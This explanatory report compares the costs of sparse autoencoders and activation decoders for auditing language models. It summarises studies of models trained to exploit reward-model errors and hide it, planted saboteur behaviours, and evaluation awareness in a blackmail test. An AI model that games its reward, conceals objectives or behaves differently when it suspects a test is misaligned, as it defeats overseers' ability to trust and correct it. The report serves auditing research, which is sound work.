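# What a finding costs: activation decoders and sparse autoencoders in model auditing

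## What are the two workflows, and where does each spend compute and labour?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Before releasing a model, a developer may audit it, searching for behaviour that nobody intended, such as a habit of flattering users or a goal that the model denies having. Most auditing consists of talking to the model and reading its replies, but a model can give good replies for bad reasons. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compare such a model to a corporate spy who does the day job well while working towards something else, and they argue that an audit has to uncover the reasons behind the behaviour.

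Some auditors examine a model's internal computations with sparse autoencoders or activation decoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a computation into a list of labelled parts, and an activation decoder is a language model trained to describe the computation in plain language. The two tools take money and time at different stages of the work, so a cost comparison has to start with what an auditor does with each.

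### Activations

A model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token. An activation is a vector, or long list of numbers. A 200-token prompt in an 80-layer model produces 200 × 80 = 16,000 activations, and a person can't interpret the raw numbers.

Auditors examine activations because they can carry information that never reaches the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model is given information that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. The model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario. Nobody can directly observe what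 the model "believed", so the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic and checked whether such references became rarer. The rate fell or stayed level in all eleven, though several differences were within noise.

### The sparse autoencoder workflow

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define the network with two equations. For an activation x,

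f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first equation turns x into f(x), a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of which the function σ sets to zero. The second multiplies each remaining feature by its strength and adds the results to give a rebuilt activation x̂. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises the number of active features.

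The work starts with running the target model (the model under audit) over a large body of text and recording its activations, the values it computes at each token. The text needs no annotation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, used only unlabelled activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, stored the activations on disk because regenerating them for every new SAE would have cost more, and shared them between several training jobs at the same layer.

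The next step is to train the dictionaries. A standard SAE covers one location in the model, so the number of dictionaries depends on how much of the model the auditor wants to see. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three locations in every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Marks and colleagues ran their later experiments with one SAE at the middle layer. Both choices are reasonable, but the first takes far more compute.

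The features in a newly trained dictionary have numbers but no descriptions. Dictionaries can have a million features, so another language model usually works out what each one responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which a second model receives snippets of text on which the feature is active and proposes a short description, called the feature label. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this approach input-based and contrasts it with output-based labelling, which is based on the words a feature makes the model more likely to produce.

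Once the features are labelled, an auditor can search the labels for a suspicious word, which anyone can do for Gemma 3 on the public site Neuronpedia. The auditor can also run the target model on a chosen prompt and rank the features by how strongly they activate, either at one token or summed over all tokens. Marks and colleagues generally got better results from the sum, especially when they did not know which token to look at.

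Their study also shows how an auditor can get from browsing features to a hypothesis. An auditor who knew nothing about how the target had been trained gave it the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature activated most strongly on training documents about errors in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's replies during training. This correctly suggested that the target had learned about these errors and was exploiting them. Marks and colleagues later found the same documents through a plain search of the training data with the same sentence, so the case illustrates the workflow well but is weak evidence that the auditor needed an SAE.

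The last step is to test the hypothesis. An auditor can read the training documents behind a feature, question the model about their content, or steer the model, which means artificially raising or lowering the feature's activation, and see whether the behaviour changes. Steering results can be hard to interpret. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the size of the effect typically made sense but the direction often did not, and some features that should have encouraged a behaviour suppressed it.

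### The activation decoder workflow

An activation decoder is a language model trained to take activations as input and describe them in text. It usually begins as a copy of the target model. An activation oracle (AO) answers the auditor's questions about given activations. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description without being asked a question, and a second model can rebuild the activation from that description.

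The two need different training data. For an AO, the designer must supply activations together with questions whose answers are already known. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, drew these from three sources:

- conversations in which hidden instructions give the model a persona, with questions about that persona;
- existing classification datasets recast as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive;
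- ordinary text, where the task is to predict the words just before or after the activation.

The third source is practically unlimited because any text will do. An NLA needs only activations and a starter set of summaries written by another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the summaries because an untrained copy of the target produced nonsense when they fed it an activation.

Training an AO means fine-tuning the copy on those questions and answers. Training an NLA means training two copies together, one that turns an activation h into text and one that turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

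FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) ÷ (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate reach 0.6 to 0.8. They also made false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as FVE rose, so a good score does not show that the text is true.

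An auditor using a decoder has to choose which tokens to read, because the decoder generates fresh text for each activation or question and reading a long transcript in full soon becomes impractical. A sample can miss things, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per transcript when looking for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. On the blackmail test, this flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written remarks did, apparently because the remarks took up a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long. Even the decoder's output for tokens right next to the remarks showed no sign of them.

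The choice of layer also matters, and an NLA's designer makes it before training. In an audit of a model with a known hidden objective, an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms related to that objective, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model's layers did not. AOs are more flexible. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on activations from three depths, and the recipe used in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) feeds in activations from every layer.

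With an AO, the auditor next writes a question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and repeats it with the two options swapped, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. With an NLA, the auditor reads its output instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, because recurring claims were true more often. Names and quotations in the output are frequently wrong.

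Asking a question lets the auditor look for something specific, but it also gives the oracle a cue for guessing the answer. If the question is whether the model has taken the user for a Russian speaker, an oracle can produce a plausible yes without using the activation, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem called text inversion, where the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that, which tells an auditor who already has the text little. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic adds that an oracle may infer a conclusion that the target model never reached, and that it does not report anything the auditor did not ask about. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers are plain sentences with no indication of how certain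 they are.

Testing is therefore important. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one case, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, searched the data, and found such examples. The description that mentioned Russian was only a lead, while the malformed data is a confirmed finding, meaning a distinct claim about the target model that has passed a check independent of the tool that suggested it.

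### Auditing agents and planted behaviours

A person can do the browsing, questioning and testing, or leave it to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a target model on its own using tools. Anthropic presented three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), arguing that human audits take time and are hard to validate. A run is one complete investigation by an agent, from first query to final report. The query budget is the limit on tool calls, token positions or generated tokens in a run.

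Giving an agent a tool takes a lot of preparation. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues let their agent chat with the target model and added one further tool at a time. For the SAE tool, they ran the target on 50 generic prompts, took the strongest features at each token, and used another model to discard both features that only concerned syntax and tokens whose features shared no theme. For the AO tool, they asked the oracle one standard question five times at each token of the same prompts. The agent could not choose the tokens or write its own question, so the benchmark tests a rather restricted version of an oracle. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of both tools too long and noisy for an agent, and they developed the filters through several rounds of trial and error, which per-run totals do not include.

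Audits of ordinary models are hard to score because nobody has a list of what there is to find. If an auditor reports nothing, they may have missed a problem, or there may have been none. Researchers therefore deliberately train known behaviours, called planted behaviours, into a target model so that a grader can compare audit reports with a known answer. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on the documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective of exploiting these errors.

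Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours across 56 target models. Their agent ends each run with ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models alongside three saboteurs, so they could also count false alarms.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their models already had, so an agent can report a real problem and get no credit in the scores. They also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that are easier to read than those of a fault that emerged gradually over a whole training process.

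### The cost lines

A fixed cost occurs once, when a tool is built, while a variable cost recurs with each audit, run or query. The usual unit for compute is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor working for one hour. A figure in GPU-hours means little without the processor type.

| Cost line | SAE workflow | Decoder workflow | Fixed or variable | Compute or labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
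| Training | Collect activations; train a dictionary for each chosen location | Build training data; train the decoder (two models for an NLA) | Fixed | Mostly compute; labour to design the data and settings |
| Labelling | A language model writes a label for each feature | None, since the output is already text | Fixed | Compute |
| Preparation for a new target | Reuse, adapt or retrain the dictionaries; relabel if the features change | Reuse the decoder or train it further | Variable: once per target, shared by all runs on it | Compute; labour to check the fit |
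| Running | Run the target, then apply the SAE to its activations | Run the target, then generate text for each chosen activation or question | Variable | Compute |
| Reading | Go through active features and the examples behind their labels | Choose tokens; write questions or read descriptions for themes | Variable | Labour, or compute if an agent does it |
| Confirming | Search training data, try new prompts, steer the model | The same checks | Variable | Both |

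Preparation for a new target is the hardest item to estimate. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an original model and applied it to fine-tuned versions without further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also transfer well between fine-tuned versions, but they did not study this carefully, and for their auditing experiment they initialised the NLA from the target itself. For SAEs, Sheshadri and colleagues reused public dictionaries and labels made for the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. McDougall and colleagues adapted their base-model SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training them further on the chat models' replies.

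Reusing a trained SAE saves compute, but the SAE may lack features the audit needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier auditing agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the documents that produced the planted behaviour, and failed with one whose training text did not. An auditor of a real model does not know which documents those would be, and so cannot easily tell whether a reused SAE is missing the relevant feature.

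## What does it cost to train and label sparse autoencoders across a model's layers?

Training a single SAE can take from a few minutes to several hundred GPU-hours, and covering every layer of a large model probably takes tens of thousands. The total grows quickly because the developer has to train a separate SAE for each layer, each location within the layer, and each version of the dictionary.

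### From the training objective to a cost per token

McDougall and colleagues start from the following objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Fewer active features are easier to read but usually reconstruct the activation less accurately, so developers often train several versions of a dictionary at different sparsity levels. In Gemma Scope 2, the penalty pulls the count towards a target, and the dictionaries that cover every layer come with targets of 10 and 100 active features.

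The cost depends mainly on the size of the two weight matrices. If an activation has d numbers and the dictionary has n features, W_enc and W_dec hold dn weights each, or 2dn together. For every token of training text:

- computing f(x) and x̂ takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, which is 4dn operations;
- working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, which is 8dn.

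This gives roughly 12dn operations per token, a slight overestimate because training adjusts the weights but not x, which saves up to 2dn operations.

The target model also has to process the text. A forward pass, which runs the text through the model without training it, takes about two operations per parameter per token. With a large target, this can take more compute than training the SAE. But each pass produces activations at every layer, so the same pass can be used to train SAEs at many layers.

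Sparse implementations skip the zeros in f(x). If only k features are active, the decoder needs only their columns of W_dec, and training adjusts only their weights. The encoder still has to compute all n strengths to find the active features, which takes 2dn operations. Since k is tiny compared with n, the total falls from 12dn towards 2dn, at most a sixfold reduction. The real reduction is smaller because fetching scattered columns from memory is slow. McDougall and colleagues tried sparse code on a type of SAE that fixes the number of active features per batch, but did not find it worth extending to the type they released, in which the number varies. Sparse code was more useful for dictionaries that span several layers at once, where it reduces the growth in computation from quadratic to roughly linear in the number of layers.

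### A worked example: Gemma 3 27B

Suppose a developer wants SAEs for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Gemma Scope 2. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues list dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 features at every layer, but they don't give a token count or activation width. They largely kept the training method of *Gemma Scope*, which used 8 billion tokens for dictionaries of the larger size, so 8 billion is a reasonable guess for the token count.

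The estimates in the table also assume:

- an activation width of 5,376 and 62 layers;
- ordinary (dense) computation at 12dn operations per token;
- a sustained speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, which is about 40% of its peak for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Estimated item | Arithmetic | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Train one SAE with 262,144 features | 12 × 5,376 × 262,144 × 8 billion = 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations | 94 |
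| Run the target as far as its middle layer | 2 × 13.5 billion × 8 billion = 2.16 × 10²⁰ operations | 150 |
| One SAE at the middle layer, in total | 94 + 150 | 244 |
| One SAE at each layer, with a shared forward pass | 62 × 94 + 300 | 6,100 |
| One SAE at each layer, with separate forward passes | 62 × (94 + 150) | 15,100 |
| Three locations per layer and two sparsity levels, with a shared forward pass | 62 × 3 × 2 × 94 + 300 | 35,300 |

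For a single layer, most of the compute time goes to running Gemma. For the full set, the SAEs take nearly all of the time, and Gemma's forward pass takes less than 1%. Sparse code therefore matters much more for the full set. In the ideal case, it would cut the total from 244 to about 166 hours for a single layer, and from 35,300 to about 6,100 hours for the full set.

The figures are proportional to the token count and assume that data reaches the processors fast enough. This is a constraint in practice, since training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B for *Gemma Scope* required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. The table excludes failed runs, the smaller dictionaries (about 1,100 hours at 4 billion tokens each) and the versions adapted for the chat model.

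### What the large suites disclose

The first *Gemma Scope* (2024) is still the best-documented large suite. It has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting every sparsity level, with more than 30 million features between them. Training used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations to disk. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the suite covers.

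GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²², or about 44,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed above. The H100 figure is an estimate because the team used Google's own TPU chips.

*Gemma Scope* also gives a measured training speed. Eight TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds when training a dictionary of 131,000 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes 8 billion ÷ 4,096 × 0.045 seconds = 24.4 hours on eight chips, or about 195 chip-hours per SAE, not counting the compute needed to run Gemma 2.

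Storing 8 billion activations from one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. The *Gemma Scope* team calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expect this advantage to disappear when disk space is limited or when a developer knows all the training settings in advance and can train everything at once.

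Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement of Gemma Scope 2 reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters, but no compute figure. The storage total is consistent with the token count assumed in the worked example. At 4 bytes per number, 8 billion activations of width 5,376 take up 172 terabytes, so storing them for three locations in each of 62 layers would require 32 petabytes, which leaves ample room for the four smaller models and the other tools in the release. The parameter total fits less well. The 372 large dictionaries in the last row of the table would have about 1 trillion weights (372 × 2.8 billion) before counting anything else in the suite. Either "over 1 trillion" is a loose lower bound, or the team trained fewer large dictionaries than the published list of sizes suggests, in which case the estimate of 35,300 hours is too high.

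### What small academic runs took

Most researchers train SAEs on much smaller models with far less text. Five papers report times that can be converted to GPU time per SAE: *Aligned Training* (2026), *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026). The last column of the table is the reported time multiplied by the number of GPUs and divided by the number of SAEs.

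| Source | Reported run | GPU-hours per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| *Aligned Training* | 50 million tokens; 13 minutes on one H100 | 0.2 (H100) |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Gemma 2 2B, 500 million tokens; 30 SAEs in 17 hours on two A800s | 1.1 (A800) |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Gemma 2 9B, 500 million tokens; 30 SAEs in 60 hours on two A800s | 4 (A800) |
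| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 300 million tokens; 3 hours on one H100 | 3 (H100) |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 1.5 billion tokens; 12 hours on one H100 | 12 (H100) |
| Cui and colleagues | Pythia 160M; 24 hours on one A100 | 24 (A100) |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen3-1.7B, 80 GB of text; 29 hours on four A100s | 116 (A100) |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, same text; 44 hours on eight A100s | 352 (A100) |

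The size of the target model explains little of this range. Cui and colleagues needed a day for Pythia 160M, a very small model, while *Aligned Training* used the same model with runs of about 13 minutes. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, the smaller Qwen model cost three times as much as the larger one, with the same text and the same ratio of features to activation width. The 12dn formula predicts that the larger model would cost more, so software and hardware efficiency must have made a large difference. Operation counts are therefore useful for estimating how costs scale, but they don't reliably predict a particular team's costs.

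Training the final SAEs is also only part of the compute a project uses. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) used about 480 H100-hours (20 GPU-days), including preliminary experiments, and trained each SAE on 1 billion tokens. *C²R* (2026) used 300 hours on an H800 for all its training, plus about one GPU-hour to evaluate each SAE.

Evaluation can take more compute than training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training 16 SAEs took about 84 H100-hours, while evaluating them at many points during training took 500 to 650. That total is unusually high because the study was about evaluation. But it covered 244 snapshots, so running all six tests on one snapshot took two to three H100-hours, nearly as much as training one of the smaller SAEs. A developer who wants to check a new SAE before using it in an audit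 should allow for this compute.

### Labelling the features

A trained sparse autoencoder is hard to search until its features have labels. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 (about 0.09 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 0.6 cents). Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000 (about 13 cents per feature).

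Most of the saving came from using fewer tokens to check labels. Earlier methods asked a model to predict from the label how strongly the feature would activate on every token, which used about 24,000 input tokens per feature. EleutherAI instead showed the model five snippets and asked which ones contained the feature, using fewer than 800 input tokens.

These prices are more than two years old, but the token counts make it easy to update them. Writing one label took about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens, so for a million features:

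labelling cost = 963 × input price + 30 × output price

with both prices in dollars per million tokens. A model that charged $1 for input and $5 for output, for instance, would label a million features for about $1,100. One five-snippet check of each label would add about $840.

At 2024 prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelling a million features cost $3,400 and checking each label once cost $2,540. Labelling and checking the 262,144 features for one layer of Gemma 3 27B would therefore cost about $1,600. The 244 H100-hours in the worked example would cost about $730 at an assumed $3 per hour, so labelling a layer could cost more than training its SAE. Labelling and checking one dictionary at each of the 62 layers would cost about $97,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about $4,600 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

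Checking labels more thoroughly costs considerably more. In its own experiments, EleutherAI scored each label on 70 snippets rather than five. At five snippets per request, this would take 14 requests per label and cost about $35,600 per million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Cheap labels also have weaknesses that matter in an audit. The open models that EleutherAI tested wrote somewhat worse labels than Claude. Labels based only on a feature's strongest activations did not describe its weaker ones well, although sampling from the whole range helped. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences from a label, a significant fraction of labels produced none that activated the feature.

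Some features have no visible pattern in the text that activates them. One responded to a mix of function words and punctuation, and could be interpreted only when the labelling model was also given the words the feature promoted ("her", "she" and "herself"). An auditor who searched labels for gender would have missed this feature if its label had described only the input text. Labelling features only when they turn up in an audit would save most of the money, but the auditor could not then search the whole dictionary by keyword.

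### Ways to spend less

Using an SAE that somebody else has trained takes the least compute. Besides the Gemma suites, public SAEs exist for Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen3 models. A single project can also reuse its own SAE across experiments. *SAEPO* (2026) spent 8.1 GPU-hours on an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B and used it unchanged in both mathematics and coding experiments.

An auditor who reuses an SAE accepts the developer's choice of model, layers and training text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B. The 8B SAEs would not help an auditor who wanted to work at the middle layer, as Marks and colleagues did. The SAEs were trained on educational web pages, a poor match for an audit of chat behaviour, because an SAE can miss concepts that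 its training text lacks. Further training on suitable text can reduce the mismatch. McDougall and colleagues report that training on chat data converged faster when they started from the base-model SAEs, and they cite earlier work in which most features carried over.

For a model without public SAEs, a developer could build a different kind of dictionary. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, skip the gradual adjustment of weights altogether. Their dictionary consists of real activations from the target model, and they build it as follows:

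1. Take a new activation and find the dictionary entry that matches it best.
2. Subtract that entry's contribution, find the best match for what is left, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the remaining error is above a chosen threshold, add the new activation to the dictionary.

Training an ITDA dictionary takes about 1% of the tokens and 1% of the time that an SAE needs. In the worked example, this would cut 244 H100-hours to two or three. The saving let Leask and colleagues build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each entry comes with a label of sorts, the prompt and token that produced it. An auditor would find a description more convenient, because they would still have to work out what the entry has in common with the activation under study.

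Leask and colleagues measured the loss of quality by replacing a model's activations with rebuilt ones and checking how much worse the model became at predicting text. ITDA did about as well as SAEs or slightly worse on the Pythia models, but substantially worse on Gemma 2. ITDA and SAEs had comparable scores for how well a language model could describe their entries.

ITDA also shifts some computation from training to later use, because every new activation needs the repeated search in steps 1 and 2, while an SAE needs one pass through its encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured another method that uses a repeated search and found that it needed more computation per token than conventional SAEs, in both training and use. Leask and colleagues suggest that ITDA could reveal worrying changes after fine-tuning, such as increased flattery, but they did not test this, so its value for auditing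 is unknown.

Developers could also keep the ordinary SAE and train it on less text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, across three target models and four types of SAE. By 25 to 50 million activations, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the reference SAEs. Results on tests of whether a single feature could identify a given concept also changed little, and the quality of automatic labels did not consistently improve with more data.

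The features themselves were less stable. Ghosh and colleagues counted a feature as recovered only if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same feature in the reference SAE, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction). For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of recovered features was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For an older type, the share rose from 28% to 47%. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the SAE trained on less data responded to medical terms, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

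These percentages probably overstate the harm done by using less data. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on identical data learned substantially different features when they started from different random weights, so even a second SAE trained on the full data would not match the first perfectly. An auditor also needs only a feature that reveals the problem, which doesn't have to match one in a reference SAE.

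The greater risk of training on fewer tokens is missing rare concepts. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would turn up about 8,000 times in 8 billion tokens, but only 50 times in 50 million and five times in 5 million. A sparse autoencoder could easily lack a feature for such a concept and still reconstruct activations well on average, and the behaviour an auditor is looking for may well be that rare.

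The compute saving is uncertain too. Ghosh and colleagues generated a full stream of activations and discarded most of them, so their target models still had to process all the text. By the earlier arithmetic, a developer who ran only 50 million tokens through Gemma 3 27B would need about 1.5 H100-hours for one layer instead of 244. But their dictionaries had at most 65,536 features, a quarter as many as in the worked example, and larger dictionaries may need more data. *Gemma Scope* trained its largest dictionaries on four times as many tokens as its smallest.

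## What does it cost to train an activation decoder, and how does that compare?

Training an activation oracle takes much less compute than training a large sparse autoencoder (SAE), while training a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) takes more. For Gemma 3 27B, an oracle would probably take about 35 H100-hours and an SAE at one layer about 244, while an NLA at one layer took 576. An NLA takes so much more than an oracle because the oracle learns from answers that already exist, while training an NLA can require generating and scoring a million descriptions.

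### Training an activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about 1 million examples, or 65 million tokens. Of these examples, 600,000 were text prediction tasks, drawn equally from web pages and chats. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, 48,000 from each of seven classification datasets, and 64,000 were questions about hidden instructions.

The activations came in equal shares from layers 25%, 50%, and 75% of the way through the target model.

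To feed an activation v into the oracle, they put a placeholder token in its prompt. After the oracle's second layer, they changed its own activation h at that token to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula adds a vector that points in the same direction as v but has the length of h, which brings activations from different layers to a consistent size. The rest is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the oracle practises predicting the correct answer token by token.

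Karvonen's team kept costs down by training a low-rank adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen weights of the copied model. A rank-64 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. With the adapter switched off, the oracle is identical to the target, so the same copy could generate the training activations on demand. The team therefore did not need the petabytes of storage that the Gemma Scope suites used.

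Training took about 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B, 12 H100-hours for Gemma 2 9B and 90 H200-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so the hours are roughly comparable. Each run took about 1.3 GPU-hours per billion parameters, which gives the estimate of 27 × 1.3 = 35 GPU-hours for a 27B model. Training takes so few GPU-hours mainly because it uses only 65 million tokens, less than 1% of the 8 billion assumed for the SAEs in the worked example.

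Each of these figures covers one successful run. Karvonen and colleagues tried six values on Gemma 2 9B to choose a learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch changes the weights. If each trial was a full run, the search took 6 × 12 = 72 H100-hours. A developer who follows their recipe can skip most of this search.

### What a larger training set buys

An experiment on Qwen3-8B compared three training sets. The first had 400,000 examples, all classification questions or questions about hidden instructions. The second also had 400,000 examples, but 60% were text prediction. The third was the full set of 1 million examples.

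The mixed set of 400,000 examples did better than the question-only set on most measures, even though only 160,000 of its examples were questions. The full set did best overall. If the cost is proportional to the number of examples, training on each smaller set took about 4 H100-hours, and the full set's other 600,000 examples added 6 hours, or $18 at the $3 per hour assumed earlier. The extra training is well worth $18 to anyone who plans to use the oracle more than once.

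*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that most of the gain on its tests came in the first 10% of training, and recommends using short runs to decide whether to include a new training task.

Other additions to the training set were poor value. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B at the same three depths and paid about $1,000 to have GPT-5 mini label 20,000 features from each. They then turned the best labels into questions for the oracle. The results were mixed, with little improvement on the auditing tests and a few small regressions. They left this data out of the final recipe. The labels alone cost more than 30 times as much as the oracle's computing time, which cost roughly $30.

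A developer could also train a smaller model to read a large target's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared a 12B model and a separate 4B model as decoders of the 12B model's activations. The smaller decoder needed 57% less GPU time for one pass through both stages of training, partly because the activations were already stored and the 12B model did not have to stay in memory. Its prediction error on held-out examples was slightly higher (1.66 against 1.60).

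### Training a natural-language autoencoder

The model in an NLA that describes an activation h is called the verbalizer, and the one that produces the rebuilt activation ĥ is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them as follows:

1. Cut a piece of text off at a random point, run the target model on it, and record the activation h at the last token.
2. Ask another model (they used Claude Opus 4.5) to read the same text and summarise what a language model would use to predict the next words.
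3. Fine-tune the verbalizer to write the summary when given h, and the reconstructor to produce h when given the summary. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
4. Take a new activation, sample several descriptions of it from the verbalizer, and rebuild the activation from each one.
5. Adjust the verbalizer to make the better descriptions more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new activations.

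The last two steps make the following loss as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The verbalizer can't, because its output is a sequence of distinct words, and there is no smooth way to trace the error back through them. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for each description:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The algorithm used to train the public NLAs makes a description more likely if its reward is above the average for descriptions of the same activation.

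Neither formula requires the text to be readable. In early experiments without a warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while FVE rose. The warm start prevents this at the beginning, and a penalty on changes to the verbalizer's writing helps keep the text readable later.

*NLA Models*, released by the Hugging Face user kitft, includes a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion for Gemma 3 27B. The reconstructor is smaller because it keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it reconstructs. Together, the two models have about 16 times as many parameters as an SAE with 262,144 features at one layer of Gemma 3 27B.

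Much of the extra work is generating text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used 500 training steps for Qwen3-8B, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation. Training therefore generated 500 × 256 × 8 = 1,024,000 descriptions of up to 150 tokens each, for 128,000 activations. An SAE in the worked example processes 8 billion activations and generates no text.

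### The 576 GPU-hours for Gemma 3 27B

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report one figure for training compute. Reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each, and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 H100-hours (36 hours × 16 H100s).

The figure leaves out:

- the summaries and fine-tuning for the warm start;
- earlier runs that failed or served to choose settings, including the factor by which to scale each activation before inserting it, to which the verbalizer is fairly sensitive;
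- evaluation and the researchers' own time;
- any layer other than the one they chose.

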